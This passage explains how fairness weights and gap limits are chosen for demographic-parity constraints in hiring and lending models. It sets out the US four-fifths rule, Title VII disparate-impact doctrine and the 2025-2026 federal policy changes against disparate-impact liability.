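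The effect of the weight λ depends on the scale of the prediction loss as much as on the scale of the penalty. If two programs use the same penalty, but one sums the log-loss over a batch of 100 people and the other averages it, the first needs a λ 100 times as large for the same balance. The base of the logarithm also affects the choice of λ, because a log-loss in bits is 1.44 times as large as the same loss in natural units.

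The same formula can also behave differently on another data set. In the prototype method, for example, the balance between the penalty and the prediction loss depends on the number of people in the data. The patient records that Zemel and colleagues used cover about 147 times as many people as the German credit data. With similar training splits, a given A_z/A_y therefore makes the penalty about 147 times weaker on the patient records, relative to the prediction loss. Zemel and colleagues used the same grid for both data sets, so the highest ratio they tried on the patient records, 100, corresponds to a ratio of about 0.7 on the German data.

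Even with identical scaling, the right weight depends on the base rates, the group sizes, and how strongly the useful features predict group membership. A team that retrains on new applicants should therefore keep its metric and limit but run a short new sweep around the old weight.

### Where a limit can come from

One reference point for the limit is the gap in the labels, which a perfect predictor would reproduce. On Adult this gap is 0.197, so a limit of 0.197 means that the model should not widen the recorded difference, and a limit of 0.10 means that it should roughly halve it. Zemel and colleagues noted that equal rates may be the wrong target if the outcome is truly related to the group, as success at university might be. Their method can instead aim for rates that differ by a set amount, but they call this a quota system and say they would prefer some control that is not a quota.

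How strict a limit the team can verify depends on the amount of test data. Suppose the true gap is 0.03, the limit is 0.05, and the model approves about 20% of each of two equal groups. To show with 95% confidence that the gap is below the limit, the team needs a standard error of about 0.012, which takes about 2,200 people in each group. Even then, the model would pass only about half the time. A limit of 0.04 would halve the margin between the true gap and the limit, so the team would need four times as many people.

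Law is another possible source. The best-known number in US employment law is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the EEOC (2024) regulations, a selection rate below four fifths of the rate for the most successful group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who finds adverse impact has to justify the selection procedure, but failing the four-fifths rule does not by itself make the procedure unlawful.

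The rule compares the two rates by their ratio, while the parity gap is their difference, and the two can disagree.

| | Higher selection rate | Lower selection rate | Difference | Ratio | Gap limit of 0.05 | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.83 | Fails | Passes |
| Management trainees | 6% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.50 | Passes | Fails |

For a selective programme, the gap can be small even when one group's chances are half as good as the other's. The ratio depends on which outcome one counts. The trainee programme rejects 94% of one group and 97% of the other, so the ratio is 0.97 for rejections but 0.5 for acceptances.

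If a positive decision in Zhao and Gordon's models were a job offer, the four-fifths rule would require women's approval rate to be at least 0.8 times men's. Their table gives no approval rates, but a group's approval rate can differ from its base rate by at most the group's error rate. At weight 1, women's approval rate is therefore at most 20.3%. With a gap of 0.113, men's rate is at most 31.6%, and the ratio is at most 0.64. The models with smaller weights fail the rule by even more. At weight 5, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.87, so the model that is best at every exchange rate between gap and error from 0.057 to 8.75 may pass or fail. The two approval rates would be needed to tell which.

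Under the guidelines, a ratio below four fifths may also not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. For example, if an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. A ratio above four fifths can still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. With 50,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 60% and 55%, the ratio is 0.92, but the difference is about 16 standard errors from zero.

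A hiring model is often only one stage of a process. Under the guidelines, the agencies usually do not examine each stage if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. An employer could then use a screening model with a ratio of 0.7 if later stages made up for it. There are some exceptions, such as procedures that prolong the effects of earlier discrimination.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

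Under the guidelines, an employer choosing between two "substantially equally valid" selection procedures should use the one with less adverse impact. An employer who has to validate a procedure should also look for such alternatives. A sweep over weights is an efficient way to look, because each weight produces a candidate.

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a person who complains of disparate impact must show that a particular practice weighs more heavily on one group, whatever the employer intended. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the complainant may treat the whole process as one practice, which could matter for a neural network.

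It is hard to say how much accuracy an employer must give up for an alternative. Compared with the unpenalised network, the weight-5 network makes 136 more mistakes among 15,060 people and has a gap 15.7 points smaller. One could fairly call the two "substantially equally valid", but an employer could answer that a model with more mistakes is not equally good, and the phrase has no numerical limit on extra mistakes. For a hiring tool, validity also means predicting important parts of job performance, which a low error rate on past hiring decisions would not establish.

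Islam and colleagues looked for fairer models with the same error rate. Such a search should come before any debate about how much accuracy to give up for fairness, because finding such a model would make that debate unnecessary.

### Group-specific thresholds in US employment law

Setting a separate score threshold for each group on an ordinary model achieves parity with the least loss of accuracy, but doing so can be illegal in US hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has made it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to use different cutoffs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate thresholds for a model that scores job applicants would be legally safe only if the model did not count as such a test.

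The wording also covers anyone who would "otherwise alter the results" on one of those grounds. A fair encoder that takes the applicant's group as an input, as the prototype method and normalizing flows do, can give a man and a woman with identical records different scores, which looks hard to distinguish from adjusting their scores. An encoder that is trained with group labels but then uses only the record gives identical records the same score. This makes it easier to defend legally than group thresholds, even though it may lose much more accuracy.

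This argument may not succeed. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better on it. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to be liable if it kept the results. Someone could argue that choosing a fairness weight to change the racial make-up of those selected is similar. One reply is that New Haven acted after candidates had taken the exam, while a sweep takes place before anyone applies.

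### US policy in late 2026

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 turned federal policy against disparate-impact liability. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the order directs the EEOC to take all appropriate action to stop enforcing such claims. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that the agency decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can have built-in biases.

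On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on the subject are unconstitutional. The opinion itself, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), keeps a narrower form of liability, as a way to uncover practices that probably involve intentional discrimination. It contains three restrictions:

- An employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumptively job-related.
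- A complainant must prove that the specific practice caused the difference between the groups.
- A complainant must also identify an alternative that has less impact and is equally effective, taking cost and other burdens into account.

Under the last of these, the weight-5 network would probably not qualify as an alternative, because it makes more mistakes. If its effectiveness were open to reasonable debate, the employer's judgement would prevail. A network with the same error rate and a smaller gap might still qualify.

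The Office of Legal Counsel also argues in the opinion that even a neutral-looking action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On that reading, an employer who raised λ to bring the selection rates of two racial groups together would be at legal risk even if the model never received anyone's race.

Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported a similar step for schools in July, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported that the Federal Trade Commission would no longer bring disparate impact cases.

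The EEOC, the main agency behind the four-fifths rule, is close to withdrawing its support. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind its part of the guidelines, effective January 2027. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The rescission would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines, and the Labor Department's copy, the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, was still in the federal regulations in June.

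The statute remains in force. The opinion gives the executive branch's reading of it, but courts interpret it for themselves, and Epstein Becker Green calls the opinion "not an obituary" for disparate-impact liability. In *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026), experts advised employers to keep analysing adverse impact. It is therefore still sensible for a designer to record both groups' selection rates and the alternatives considered, but a ratio of 0.8 is no longer a dependable target.

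### Who should set the limit

One argument for having an outside authority choose the weight is that the model's mistakes hurt the company that developed it, while an unfair gap mostly hurts rejected applicants. The company can also use a sweep over weights to find many ways to justify the model it already wanted. Zemel and colleagues gave the task of cleaning the data to an impartial party for a related reason.

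Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, makes the legal version of this case in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. She considers disparate-impact law, which tests whether a screening device measures what the job requires, one of the few existing tools for holding employers to account until Congress passes new laws. While she was chair, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) set out how the existing requirements might apply to selection tools that use AI.

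The Office of Legal Counsel argues against holding employers liable for unequal results. It says that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so this liability gives employers a strong reason to balance their hiring by group. The office describes the EEOC's approach as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". It also objects to the burden of proof. An employer who wants to justify a test by showing that its scores predict performance must document 34 essential items, and many will find it cheaper to adjust their hiring so that they never have to justify the test.

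Former EEOC leaders have replied to the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, they argue that Supreme Court decisions over many years have treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also criticise the opinion for relying heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

The incentive that worries the Office of Legal Counsel is real. A designer who raises the fairness weight only until the ratio reaches 0.8 is fitting the model to a legal threshold, and the extra errors serve no purpose connected with the job. But the objection is much weaker against a duty to look for equally accurate models with a smaller gap, because that duty sets no target for either group and doesn't raise the error rate. A gap will remain wherever narrowing it further would increase errors, and someone then has to decide how many more errors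 to accept.

An employer or a bank knows best what its errors cost it, but it has no special authority to decide how much a demographic parity gap harms the group selected less often. A regulator has a better claim to decide that, though a single limit for every job and every loan would ignore differences in base rates and label quality. One workable arrangement is for the regulator to set the metric, the test data and the disclosure requirements, while the organisation proposes a limit on the gap for each use and defends it in public. Stating the limit as a gap, such as 0.05, would let applicants contest it, which they cannot do with a fairness weight of 5.
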